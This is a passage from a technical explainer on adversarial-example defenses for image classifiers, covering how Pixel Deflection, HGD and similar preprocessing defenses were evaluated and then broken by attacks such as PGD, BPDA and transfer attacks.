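The supplement to the conference paper, *Supplementary*, has similar results for two other classifiers. Under a C&W attack, the defense with a ten-run vote raised VGG-19's accuracy from 0% to 97.6% and Inception v3's from 7.1% to 98.5%. The defense also worked fairly well against visible perturbations. More than doubling the size of the FGSM perturbation lowered accuracy with the vote from 81.5% to 70.4%.

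The attack that did the most damage to the bare classifier was thus the easiest to undo, while plain FGSM, the crudest of the six, was the hardest. The way C&W works suggests a reason. It searches for an image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\|x' - x\|_2 + c\cdot\max\Big(Z_y(x') - \max_{k \neq y} Z_k(x'),\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z_k$ is the classifier's raw score for class $k$, $y$ is the true label, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is the size of the change. The second falls as the true class loses its lead, and stops falling once a wrong class is ahead by the margin $\kappa$. From then on, the search can improve only by making the change smaller. With a small margin, the finished image lies just past the boundary, and a slight disturbance can push it back. FGSM takes one large step and often lands well beyond the boundary.

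This explanation is incomplete, because the C&W perturbations were twice the size of DeepFool's by the paper's measure, yet the defense undid them more often. But another test also suggests that the attacked images were fragile. With ten deflections followed by smoothing, the classifier got 75.7% of a similar set of FGSM images right in a single run. Accuracy with smoothing alone had been 40.6%, so swapping ten pixels out of tens of thousands seems to have added about 35 points. With 10,000 deflections, accuracy on clean images fell to 80.3%.

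The authors chose the three settings (the number of deflections, the size of the square and $\sigma$) by trying a range of values on 300 separate images. They used one combination against every attack, which is stricter than tuning for each, but they chose it using results on the same kinds of attack that they later reported.

### The missing PGD test

Prakash and colleagues left out PGD because, they said, it does "not scale well to large images". This is a weak reason, because they used iterative FGSM, which is the same procedure without the random start. They also said C&W takes a lot of computation on large images, but included it anyway. Athalye and Carlini ran PGD on ImageNet images that April and reported no scaling problems.

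The paper's iterative attack also differed from PGD in that, by the paper's description, it stopped as soon as it found an image that the classifier got wrong. PGD as Mądry and colleagues defined it keeps raising the loss for a fixed number of steps, so it tends to go further past the decision boundary. Given how the defense performed against C&W and FGSM, going further might well have lowered the defense's score.

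Even so, adding PGD would not have closed the larger gap, because all seven attacks would have used the gradient of ResNet-50 without the defense. The paper also omits targeted attacks, which it describes as harder to make and easier to defend against.

### One set of attacks, two labels

The paper's statements about the attacker are hard to reconcile without identifying which part of the system the attacker can see in each case. As before, $m$ is the classifier and $t$ is the transformation applied to the image before classification.

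| Part of the paper | Statement | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The authors consider "white-box" attackers, who can see the classifier's weights | $m$ |
| Introduction | Attackers can easily defeat a differentiable defense by taking gradients through it | $m$ and $t$ |
| Overview of attacks | "Black-box" attackers have no access to the model and train a substitute | Neither |
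| Main results | The six attacks are "white-box" | $m$ |
| Comparison with other defenses | The attacks are "Black-box", because the attacker is unaware of the defense | $m$ |

The last two rows both describe oblivious attacks. The "Black-box" label conflicts with the paper's definition two rows above, because these attackers had access to the model and needed no substitute.

Prakash and colleagues applied this restriction to other people's defenses as well. One defense in their comparison, which randomly resizes and pads the image, had results for two attacks designed to account for the resizing. Prakash and colleagues state in the caption that they left both out. This made the comparison fair, because they had no equivalent results for their own defense, but it also shows that the literature they were using already included tests against informed attackers.

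Prakash, Moran and colleagues used "white-box" the same way in *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), which describes a defense that compresses the less important parts of an image more heavily. In that paper, a white-box attack is one that needs the classifier's internal parameters. They say they focus on such attacks because black-box ones are weaker, and add that many popular models are public. The oblivious attacker therefore has some practical relevance, since someone could download ResNet-50, attack it, and submit the resulting images to a company that uses the same network behind a private preprocessing step.

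The Pixel Deflection paper, however, did not limit its discussion to that attacker. It warned that earlier transformations seem to work until someone differentiates through them, then listed non-differentiability as the first property of its own. The deflection step depends on random draws and a yes-or-no comparison with the map, and the comparison has no useful gradient. A reader would naturally conclude that informed attackers, who had defeated the earlier defenses, would have trouble with this one.

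The Pixel Deflection paper never states outright that such attackers would fail, but it concludes that the method is "an effective defense against state-of-the-art adversarial attacks". It has no equivalent of the footnote in which Liao and colleagues conceded that their attacks were oblivious, although it cites the same work by Carlini and Wagner for a different point. The closest it comes to such a concession is the table caption, near the end of the paper.

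The experiments support only the claim that Pixel Deflection restores most labels when an attacker knows the classifier but doesn't account for the defense. No experiment tested the broader suggestion that a missing derivative protects against attackers who do account for the defense. Athalye and Carlini tested it by substituting an approximate gradient for the missing one (BPDA), and accuracy fell to 0%.

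They thank Prakash for discussing the defense with them but do not say what Prakash thought of the result. The March 30, 2018 version of the Pixel Deflection paper came out before their note, so it contains no response to it.

In *微細粒度な画像防御の探究*, presented at a Japanese computing conference in 2025, 項, 張 and 櫻井 reported that Pixel Deflection partly mitigates attacks, depending on its settings and on the image. It worked better on highly textured images than on simple ones, as one would expect from the algorithm, because neighboring pixels in a smooth area have almost the same value and copying one changes little. But the researchers do not name the attacks in their abstract or mention whether the attacker knew about the defense, so this result cannot be compared with the 0%.

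## How did attackers with full knowledge bring both defenses to zero?

In 2018, two groups of researchers attacked HGD with full knowledge of the denoiser and the classifier, and one of them also attacked Pixel Deflection. Every attack reduced accuracy to 0%. Ordinary PGD was enough to break HGD, but Pixel Deflection required one more technique because part of it has no usable derivative.

### HGD as one long network

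HGD's denoiser is a neural network made of the same kinds of layers as the classifier. It uses no random numbers, and its output goes straight into the classifier. An attacker who has both sets of weights can treat the combination, $m(t(x))$, as one longer network and run PGD on it just as they would on the bare classifier. Standard training software computes the gradient through both parts automatically.

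In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) first repeated the kind of test that Liao and colleagues had called "white-box" when evaluating HGD. They made adversarial images on the undefended classifier with a budget of 2/255 and gave them to the defended system, which classified 75% correctly, close to the 76.2% that Liao and colleagues had measured on clean images. They then ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, with the same budget, and accuracy fell to 0%.

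Uesato and colleagues' attack reduced the true class's lead in raw score over the highest-scoring wrong class, much as C&W does, instead of using the usual loss. They chose this measure because raw scores respond more linearly to small changes than probabilities do, which makes the search easier. They also started from a random point within the budget and used Adam, a standard optimizer that adjusts its step size as it goes.

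In an April 2018 note that cites this result, Athalye and Carlini kept the ordinary classification loss. They also reached 0% with a budget of 4/255, so the outcome does not depend on the choice of loss. They attacked with full knowledge because they consider an attacker who doesn't know about the defense too weak to be worth defending against.

Their targeted attacks on HGD, with target labels chosen at random, succeeded 100% of the time. This is harder than causing any misclassification at all, because ImageNet has many closely related classes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that labeling a German shepherd a Doberman may not be a meaningful mistake. A random target among 1,000 classes is usually unrelated to the picture, so a targeted attack usually can't succeed just by getting the classifier to confuse two similar breeds.

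Denoisers had failed this way before. According to Uesato and colleagues, Gu and Rigazio reported in 2014 that a denoising network protected a classifier of handwritten digits from an attacker who did not know about it, but left the combined system more vulnerable to one who did. Liao and colleagues cite the same work as the first proposal to use such a network as a defense. They also criticize defenses that hide the gradient for only making white-box adversarial examples harder to construct. HGD, to its credit, doesn't hide its gradient, but this also means that it doesn't obstruct an informed attacker.

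The denoiser may help the attacker. The budget limits how far the submitted image can differ from the original, but it doesn't limit the denoiser's output, and HGD's corrections are often larger than the perturbations they respond to. An attacker who can steer those corrections may be able to change what the classifier sees by more than the budget allows. This is a plausible but unproven explanation for why accuracy fell to zero.

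### A substitute for the missing derivative

The same procedure fails on Pixel Deflection because the gradient can't be computed through the step that decides which pixels to replace. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had introduced a way around such steps, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in early February 2018, shortly after the first version of the Pixel Deflection paper appeared. BPDA uses the real transformation to compute the system's answer and an approximation of it to compute the gradient.

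In its simplest form, one round of the attack goes like this:

1. Run the real defense on the current image $x$ to get the transformed image $z = t(x)$.
2. Give $z$ to the classifier, compute the loss, and find the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$.
3. Use that gradient as if it were the gradient with respect to $x$.
4. Take a PGD step on $x$, bring it back within the budget, and start again.

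The third step is the approximation. In symbols,

$$\nabla_x J(m(t(x)), y) \approx \nabla_z J(m(z), y)\Big|_{z = t(x)}.$$

The exact gradient is also multiplied by the derivative of $t$. The attacker has replaced that factor with the derivative of the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Any other differentiable function that behaves like $t$ can be used instead.

BPDA resembles the oblivious attack in that both use the gradient of the bare classifier. But an oblivious attacker computes the gradient at $x$ and never learns what the defense does to the image, while an attacker using BPDA computes it at $t(x)$, the image that the classifier receives. If the defense has undone the effect of the previous step, the next gradient reflects this, and the attacker keeps adjusting $x$ until the defended system gives a wrong answer.

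The forward pass has to use the real defense. If the attacker used the identity in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, $m(t(x))$ would become $m(x)$, and the attack would be the oblivious one that Prakash and colleagues had already tested. When BPDA's inventors tried substituting in both passes, the attack failed completely against one defense and was many times less effective against another.

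### Why a rough gradient is good enough

BPDA with the identity works when $t(x)$ stays close to $x$, as it must in any preprocessing defense that preserves accuracy on clean images. Pixel Deflection's replacement step leaves about 99.9% of the pixels untouched, and for those pixels the identity's derivative is exactly right. The wavelet smoothing that follows changes more of the image but is designed to preserve the main content.

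PGD also tolerates errors in the slopes, because it uses only their signs. In the earlier example of a score that is a weighted sum of pixel values, a step of 4/255 shifts the score by about 4.2 if the attacker gets every sign right. If 10% of the signs are wrong, those pixels cancel the effect of another 10%, and the score still shifts by about 3.4. Errors that differ from one step to the next also tend to average out over many steps. But BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

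The identity is not always a good substitute. In the earlier two-pixel example, averaging exactly cancels the change that the bare classifier's gradient suggests. An attacker using the identity would get the same useless gradient at every iteration and end up at (96, 104), like the attacker who didn't know about the defense. Although $t(x)$ is close to $x$ by ordinary standards, averaging moves each pixel by 4 steps, which is as large as the whole budget. The attacker would need a better substitute, such as the true derivative of averaging, which is easy to compute here.

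A failed attack may therefore mean only that the attacker's gradient was poor. This problem persists with newer defenses that clean images with diffusion models. *DiffBreak*, by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, attributes these defenses' apparent robustness to inaccurate gradients and improper testing.

### Pixel Deflection at zero

Athalye and Carlini ran PGD on the original implementation of Pixel Deflection, using BPDA for the pixel replacement. Accuracy fell to 0% at 4/255, and their targeted attacks succeeded 97% of the time.

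Because the defense is random, the same image can get different labels on different runs. The attackers therefore counted a targeted attack as successful only if the defended system returned the chosen label on at least 9 of 10 runs. An image that produced the target label on half of all runs would have only about a 1% chance of passing, and one that produced it on 90% of runs would have about a 74% chance. Since 97% of images passed, most must have produced the attacker's label on nearly every run. Taking a majority vote over ten runs had improved Pixel Deflection's results in its original tests, but it would not have protected these images, because the attacker's label would have won.

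Prakash and colleagues had left out targeted attacks as easier to defend against. But these attacks succeeded almost every time once the attacker took the defense into account.

The result also refutes the paper's argument from non-differentiability, since the attacker only had to approximate the missing derivative. Uesato and colleagues explain why one should expect this. Anyone can make a classifier non-differentiable, for example by having it return only its top label instead of probabilities, but the images that fool it will still fool it. They are just harder to find with attacks that use derivatives.

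The attacks also had a close precedent in the breaking of Guo and colleagues' image transformations, which the Pixel Deflection paper describes as the work most similar to its own. One of these transformations drops pixels at random and fills them in again, and another rebuilds the image from patches of clean photographs. Both are random and non-differentiable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports breaking them by combining BPDA with averaging the gradient over many random draws. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest of the defenses, and targeted attacks succeeded every time.

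### Did the attackers stay within the original budgets?

An attack would prove little if it used a larger budget than the defense's original paper allowed. Athalye and Carlini describe their bound of 4/255 as "a stricter bound than considered in the original papers". This is slightly wrong for HGD, because Liao and colleagues tested at both 4/255 and 16/255, so the attack matched the smaller of their two budgets. Uesato and colleagues used 2/255, which was stricter than either.

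Pixel Deflection's budget is harder to compare, because Prakash and colleagues limited the root-mean-square (RMS) size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. For an image with $N$ pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1,

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x'_i - x_i)^2} \;\le\; \max_i |x'_i - x_i|.$$

A perturbation of at most 4/255 per pixel has an RMS size of at most 0.0157, because an RMS can't exceed the largest magnitude that goes into it. That is below the 0.02 to 0.04 the authors had aimed for.

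| Test | Limit per pixel value | RMS size | Accuracy with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGD, oblivious attacks by its authors | 4/255 | at most 0.0157 | 75.2% |
| HGD, oblivious attacks by its authors | 16/255 | at most 0.0627 | 69.2% |
| HGD, end-to-end attack by Uesato and colleagues | 2/255 | at most 0.0078 | 0% |
| HGD, end-to-end attack by Athalye and Carlini | 4/255 | at most 0.0157 | 0% |
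| Pixel Deflection, six oblivious attacks by its authors | varies | 0.02 to 0.05 | 79.9% to 92.7% |
| Pixel Deflection, end-to-end attack by Athalye and Carlini | 4/255 | at most 0.0157 | 0% |

(The Pixel Deflection authors' figures are for ResNet-50 and a single run of the defense, and cover only images that the classifier originally got right.)

The attackers worked under a stricter limit than the Pixel Deflection paper had set. Every perturbation that stays within 4/255 also stays within the paper's RMS budget of 0.02. But the RMS budget would also let an attacker switch about 107 of the 268,203 values in a 299-by-299 image from 0 to full brightness, which the 4/255 limit forbids.

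FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the maximum allowed, so the RMS size of its perturbation is close to the per-pixel limit. The FGSM perturbations in the Pixel Deflection paper had an RMS size of 0.05, which corresponds to a limit of about 13/255 per pixel. The defended classifier got 79.9% of those images right in a single run. Its accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker took the defense into account, even with less than a third of that limit.

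The smallest perturbations in the Pixel Deflection paper, from two of the attacks on VGG-19, measured 0.01, so 4/255 (about 0.016) is not stricter than every test in the paper. The paper also calls its measure "normalized" RMS error, which could mean the size of the perturbation divided by the size of the image. For an image with an RMS brightness of 0.5, a perturbation of 4/255 would then measure up to 0.031, which is in the middle of the paper's range instead of below it, but still within the budget.

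RobustML, an online catalogue of defenses and their claims, lists claimed accuracies of 75% for HGD at a perturbation size of 4/255 and 81% for Pixel Deflection at a perturbation size of 0.05. Both attacks also fall within those limits.

### What the short note leaves out

In their note, Athalye and Carlini don't report the number of PGD steps, the step size or the number of test images. They mention BPDA only for the pixel replacement, and don't say which substitute function they used or how they passed the gradient through the wavelet smoothing. The smoothing may not have been an obstacle, since soft thresholding with a fixed threshold has a slope of 0 below the threshold and 1 above it. They also don't mention averaging over random draws, but Pixel Deflection changes so few pixels that one draw per step may have been enough.

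They released the code for both attacks. For HGD, Athalye published a modified copy of TSAIL's repository. Its README repeats the budget and the 100% success rate and gives the command for rerunning the attack, but the settings are in the script. The script is in a folder called "nips_deploy", which suggests that the target was the competition entry, which has four classifiers and four denoisers, rather than the paper's single Inception v3. PGD would work on either, because the average of four differentiable networks is also differentiable.

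The number of images affects how precise the 0% is. If the defended system got none of 100 images right, its true accuracy could still be as high as about 3%, or about 0.3% with 1,000 images. Both are far below the claimed 75%. The missing step count matters even less to the conclusion. A defender who tests with too few attack steps can overstate robustness, but more steps can't lower accuracy that is already 0%. The count would mainly show how much computation the attack took.

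## Why did tests with transferred images overstate security?

Uesato and colleagues measured HGD's accuracy at 75% on transferred images and 0% under an end-to-end attack, and both figures are correct. The 75% is the share of images that HGD classified correctly under one attack, but a system is secure at a given perturbation budget only if no change within that budget produces a wrong label.

### Adversarial risk and obscurity

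Let $s(x) = m(t(x))$ be the whole defended system, $\ell$ its loss on an image, and $N_\varepsilon(x)$ the set of images within the budget of $x$. Uesato and colleagues define adversarial risk as the average loss on the worst image in each set:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in N_\varepsilon(x)} \ell(s(x'), y)\Big].$$

Usually nobody can compute this number. At 4/255, each of the 268,203 values in a 299-by-299 color image can take up to nine settings, which gives far too many combinations to check. Researchers instead pick an attack $f$, such as PGD with a certain number of steps, and measure the loss on the images it produces:

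$$\hat{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(s(f(x,y)), y)\big].$$

Uesato and colleagues call the difference the system's obscurity to that attack:

$$\text{Obscurity}(f) = L - \hat{L}(f).$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, $L$ is the share of images with at least one adversarial example within the budget, and $\hat{L}(f)$ is the share for which the attack $f$ found one. Every image counted in $\hat{L}(f)$ is also counted in $L$, so $\hat{L}(f)$ is never larger than $L$. The measured accuracy, $1 - \hat{L}(f)$, is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, $1 - L$.

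A weak attack always overstates a defense's security, and testing it on more images makes the estimate more precise without correcting that bias. Accuracy on a random sample of clean photographs is different, because chance can make it too high or too low, and a larger sample brings it closer to the true value.

A stronger attack $g$ shows that the obscurity to $f$ is at least $\hat{L}(g) - \hat{L}(f)$. HGD's measured risk rose from 0.25 with transferred images to 1 with a stronger attack. Since $L$ can't exceed 1, HGD's obscurity to the transferred images was exactly 75 percentage points.

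Some systems show no sign of such a gap. Uesato and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained network, which had learned from adversarial examples made against its own current weights. On CIFAR-10's small images, at 8/255, it scored 47% against PGD and 51% against an attack that uses no gradients. Only 0.2% of the images withstood PGD but not the gradient-free attack. Two very different searches came to nearly the same result, though this doesn't prove that PGD found every adversarial example.

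### A defense that looks safer and is more fragile

In the earlier two-pixel example, averaging the pixels made the classifier harder to fool, raising the smallest change that worked from 0.4/255 to 2/255. But a defense can also do well against transferred images while making the system easier to fool, as another invented example shows.

In a simplified example, a picture has two pixel values, $x_1 = 0.09$ and $x_2 = 0.06$, on a scale where mid-gray is 0 and darker values are negative. The undefended classifier computes the score $x_1 + x_2$, and the defended system computes $3x_1 - 2x_2$. Each makes an error when its score is negative. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 0.1.

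| Attack made on | Resulting picture | Undefended score | Defended score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | (0.09, 0.06) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Undefended classifier | (−0.01, −0.04) | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Defended system | (−0.01, 0.16) | 0.15 | −0.35 |

An attacker who knows only the undefended classifier lowers both values. The resulting image fools that classifier but not the defended system, so the defense seems to work. An attacker who knows the defended system lowers the first value and raises the second, which brings the defended score down to −0.35. The undefended classifier would label this second image correctly.

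The smallest change that fools the classifier is 0.075 without the defense and 0.03 with it. With transferred images, however, the defended system doesn't fail until the change exceeds 0.15. A tester who relied on those images would report that the defense had doubled the change an attacker needs, when the defense had actually reduced that change by more than half.

One denoiser that produces these scores adds $2x_1 - 3x_2$ to the first pixel and then passes the result to the undefended classifier. This correction is zero on the clean picture. After the first attack it is 0.10, which restores the first pixel to 0.09. After the second attack it is −0.50, which is five times the attacker's budget and helps the attacker. HGD's oversized corrections may help an attacker in the same way.

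More computation wouldn't improve the transfer test. The first attacker has already found the worst picture within the budget for the undefended classifier, so a million more steps would return the same picture and the same defended score of 0.05. A longer search of the defended system, however, can get closer to its true worst case. Uesato and colleagues would first check whether a test's attack would approach the true worst case if it ran for long enough. Many transfer tests fail this check "even in the limit", they write, because nothing guarantees that the surrogate resembles the target.

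### Why some attacks transfer

Whether an attack transfers depends largely on the angle between two gradients, as Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, showed. They treated the loss as linear for small changes and supposed that the attacker moves a distance $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, $\nabla\hat\ell$. The target's loss then rises by

$$\Delta\ell = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla\hat\ell^{\top}\,\nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat\ell\|_2} = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell\|_2\cos\theta \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell\|_2,$$

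where $\nabla\ell$ is the target's own gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the two. The right-hand side is what a white-box attacker would achieve. A transfer attacker gets the fraction $\cos\theta$ of it, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

This formula is for a budget on Euclidean distance. With a limit on each pixel, the corresponding fraction is

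$$a = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(\nabla\hat\ell)^{\top}\,\nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\ell\|_1},$$

where $\|\nabla\ell\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of all the target's slopes. In the worked example, $a$ is $(3-2)/(3+2)$, or 0.2. A transfer attacker therefore needs five times the budget of an end-to-end attacker, 0.15 instead of 0.03.

In a real image the fraction can be much smaller. If two gradients over 268,203 values were unrelated and all the slopes were about the same size, $a$ would typically be around 0.002, and the transferred perturbation would do no more harm than random noise. Attacks transfer between ordinary classifiers because their gradients are much better aligned than that.

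Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s, training surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images. When the surrogate's and target's gradients were better aligned, the perturbations made on the two models were more alike, and the transfer attack came closer to matching the white-box attack. Targets with larger gradients were also easier to fool, and simpler surrogates generally worked better because their loss varied less with the choice of training images.

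A preprocessing defense changes the gradient, so it can spoil the alignment even if the attacker has the classifier's exact weights. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that if two networks compute the same output for every input, every attack on the input transfers perfectly between them, however different they are inside. HGD and the bare classifier are the reverse case, since they share all the classifier's weights but compute different functions.

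Similarity inside the networks affects transfer to the extent that it makes them respond to input changes in the same way. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that average transfer rates between pairs of models fell from 98% to 33% to 5% as the pairs became less alike in how they arranged their internal features.

An outside attacker can't compute the alignment between the surrogate's and the target's gradients, because that requires access to the target's gradient. A defender testing a differentiable defense like HGD has both gradients, though, and could check their alignment before relying on a transfer test. If the alignment is low, a good score might reflect the choice of surrogate rather than the strength of the defense.

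The linear theory has limits. According to Demontis and colleagues, a transfer attack occasionally does more damage than a direct one, because the attacker can follow a smoother surrogate's gradient past places where the target's own gradient is misleading. Transfer tests are therefore still useful for exposing a defense that merely hides its gradient, but passing them doesn't show that a defense is strong.

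The worked example has a real counterpart in *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025), which varied the settings used to train image classifiers, including the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Lowering the learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%. Zimmer and Karame argue that a low rate produces a less smooth model, whose gradient changes more abruptly from one image to the next. Images made on a typical smooth surrogate transfer poorly to such a model, but an attacker who can search the model itself needs a smaller change to fool it. A defender who tested only with transferred images would therefore choose a low learning rate, which makes direct attacks easier.

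### The surrogate lacked the defense

HGD and Pixel Deflection scored high mainly because their test images were made on a model without the defense. The JPEG defense is a simple case of the same problem. Guo and colleagues wanted a transformation that would be hard to attack even for someone who knew it, but in their main test the attacker knew only the classifier.

Uesato and colleagues repeated that kind of test at 2/255. They ran PGD on the bare classifier until it was confidently wrong, then compressed the images and classified them again. Accuracy was 15%, compared with 0% without compression. JPEG compression involves rounding and so has no usable gradient, so they couldn't run PGD on the whole system. Instead they used SPSA, which shifts all the pixel values slightly up or down at random, tries the opposite shift, and compares the losses. By averaging thousands of these comparisons,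 the attacker can estimate the gradient of the whole system, including compression. Accuracy fell to 0% under this attack.

Testing a defense with images made on a partial copy of it may not be enough either, as the second-placed defense in the NIPS 2017 competition shows. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) described it in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*. The defense resizes each image to a random size and then places it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, giving 12,528 possible patterns. They tested it against attackers with different amounts of knowledge, starting with one who didn't know about the resizing.

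When that attacker used them, the attacks that most damaged the undefended classifier did the least damage to the defended one. DeepFool and C&W each reduced the accuracy of Inception v3 to 0%, but with random resizing it classified 98.3% and 96.9% of the same images correctly. One-step FGSM at 10/255 left accuracy at 33.0% without the defense and 52.4% with it. Xie and colleagues explain that iterative attacks overfit to details of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. C&W was also the easiest attack for Pixel Deflection to undo. An attack's success on an undefended classifier is therefore a poor guide to how severely it will test a defense.

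In their strongest test, Xie and colleagues gave the attacker a surrogate that included resizing but used a small set of patterns fixed in advance. They considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns "computationally impossible". Uesato and colleagues rebuilt the surrogate with 21 patterns and measured 36% accuracy at 2/255.

They then attacked the average loss over the defense's random choices $\omega$:

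$$\max_{x' \in N_\varepsilon(x)} \; \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[\ell(m(t_\omega(x')), y)\big].$$

The attacker doesn't need to go through every pattern. The attacker draws new random patterns as the attack proceeds, so over many steps the perturbation has to work for resizing in general, not just for 21 particular patterns. Accuracy fell to about 1%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports a similar fall, from 32.8% under the original ensemble attack to 0.0%, at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

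The table lists the results from Uesato and colleagues. It includes PixelDefend, a defense that shifts pixels toward values that are more likely under a generative model.

| Defense | Budget | Weaker attack | Accuracy | Accuracy under the stronger attack | Obscurity to the weaker attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 2/255 | Transfer from the bare classifier | 15% | 0% | 15 points |
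| Randomized resizing | 2/255 | Transfer from a copy with 21 fixed patterns | 36% | About 1% | At least 35 points |
| HGD | 2/255 | Transfer from the bare classifier | 75% | 0% | 75 points |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 | Transfer from the bare classifier, one step | 75% | 10% | At least 65 points |

HGD would rank far above JPEG compression under the weaker attacks. That ranking is fair if the attacker doesn't know about either defense, but both score 0% against an informed attacker at this budget.

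More recent experiments also suggest that the main problem was the surrogate's lack of a defense. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks across 181 models. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with an undefended surrogate lowered the average accuracy of defended targets by 4.61 percentage points. With a defended surrogate, the best attack lowered it by 17.19 points, 3.73 times as much. Defended surrogates did worse against undefended targets, so the advantage came from matching the surrogate to the target. The gap is much smaller than HGD's, but the experiment covered only transfer attacks, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the defended models would have lost under a direct attack.

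An attacker's surrogate may not need to include the exact preprocessing defense being attacked. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran PGD through one publicly available image-cleaning defense and a classifier, then tested the resulting images on other cleaning defenses in front of the same classifier. With perturbations limited to 4/255, an average of 80.4% of the attacks succeeded against these defenses, which included filters, compression and diffusion models. However, attacks made through weak cleaning methods transferred poorly to the stronger diffusion-based ones.

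Wang and colleagues warn that transfer tests can also understate security. At 16/255, a transferred perturbation may lower accuracy just by degrading the picture, even if the two models share no particular weakness. This may explain some of the accuracy that HGD lost at 16/255 in its original tests. The end-to-end results at 2/255 and 4/255, especially the targeted ones, are harder to explain this way.

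### HGD had seen the test attacks in training

HGD's good scores had a second cause: its training images included both of the attack methods that Liao and colleagues used to test it.

The alignment formula suggests how this raised the scores. An FGSM image from the bare classifier is the original plus $\varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla\hat\ell)$. Training the denoiser on such images keeps the defended system's loss low in that direction, which makes the numerator of $a$ small, but it doesn't do the same for other directions. It can therefore reduce the measured risk $\hat{L}(f)$ for attacks like those used in training while leaving $L$ unchanged. The denoiser in the worked example is an extreme case because its correction exactly matches one attack and suits no other.

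Liao and colleagues made their training images once, using networks that had no denoiser. Adversarial training instead makes new adversarial examples against the current network at every step, so if the network learns to resist changes in one direction, the next examples use another.

It is hard to say how much the familiar attacks raised the score. At 16/255, HGD scored about 13 points lower in the supplement's hardest black-box test than on the ordinary black-box set, but part of that drop must come from the change of surrogates. Familiarity was probably the smaller of the two causes. They are connected, though, because the training images helped determine how the defended system differed from the surrogate.

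### Averages and fixed attacks

The competition score had problems of its own, starting with its averaging over attacks. Four measures of accuracy, each at most as high as the one before, show what the average leaves out:

$$\text{average over attacks} \;\ge\; \text{worst single attack} \;\ge\; \text{worst attack on each image} \;\ge\; 1 - L.$$

HGD's entry had an average score of 95.3% across attacks and a worst score of 11.8% against any single attack. The share of images that survive every attack can be far lower than the worst score. For example, if two attacks each fool a different half of the images, the average and worst scores are both 50%, but an attacker who tries both attacks on every image always succeeds.

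The average also included targeted attacks, which made up about two-fifths of the submissions. Kurakin and colleagues describe them as much weaker than the non-targeted ones. Across all the defenses, the best targeted attack produced its chosen label 40.2% of the time, while the best non-targeted attack caused an error 78.2% of the time. The Tsinghua team saw no transfer in its targeted images. A targeted image that misses its target can still cause some other error, but an attack that seldom achieves its goal is a weak test of a defense.

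The attacks also couldn't adjust to the defense they were facing, and they had to finish each batch within 500 seconds. If an attack missed the limit on even one batch, the organizers left it out of the defenses' scores, which removed some of the attacks that took the most computation. Four of the five best non-targeted attacks needed more than 420 seconds per batch, so the limit probably restricted what contestants tried.

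Even so, more time would probably not have brought these attacks close to HGD's true worst case. Uesato and colleagues allowed their attacks at most 100 steps, and many finished in fewer than ten, the number used by the Tsinghua team's winning non-targeted attack. The end-to-end attack on HGD succeeded because it searched the defended system itself, while the contestants had to search other models.

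## Were these defenses also broken by attackers who never saw the weights?

HGD also failed against attackers who had no access to its denoisers, at least when they could make fairly large changes to the images. At 16/255, the largest perturbation allowed in the 2017 competition, transfer attacks fooled it on 82.6% of images in a 2019 study and on 98.1% in a 2026 benchmark. Like the 2017 contestants, these attackers computed their perturbations using only other models. They did better because their perturbations depended less on the particular model used.

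The rest of the evidence is more limited. The main transfer results for HGD use budgets of 16/255 and 32/255, whereas the end-to-end attacks needed only 2/255 or 4/255. The large comparisons described below include no query attacks on HGD and no attacks of any kind on Pixel Deflection.

Papers on transfer attacks also use "white-box" in a third way, often calling the surrogate the "white-box model" because the attacker has its weights. An attack made on such a model is a black-box attack on the target.

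### Momentum

The Tsinghua team that built HGD also wrote the attack that won the 2017 competition. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that taking more steps makes an iterative attack stronger against the surrogate but weaker against other models. At 16/255, ten steps of iterative FGSM on Inception v3 fooled that network every time, while a single step fooled it 72.3% of the time. But the ten-step images fooled Inception v4 22.8% of the time, compared with 28.2% for the one-step images.

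They argue that a long search tends to end on a peak in the surrogate's loss that other models don't have. To avoid such peaks, the attacker keeps a running total of gradients and follows the total instead of the latest gradient:

$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla_x J(m(x^{(k)}), y)}{\|\nabla_x J(m(x^{(k)}), y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{k+1}).$$

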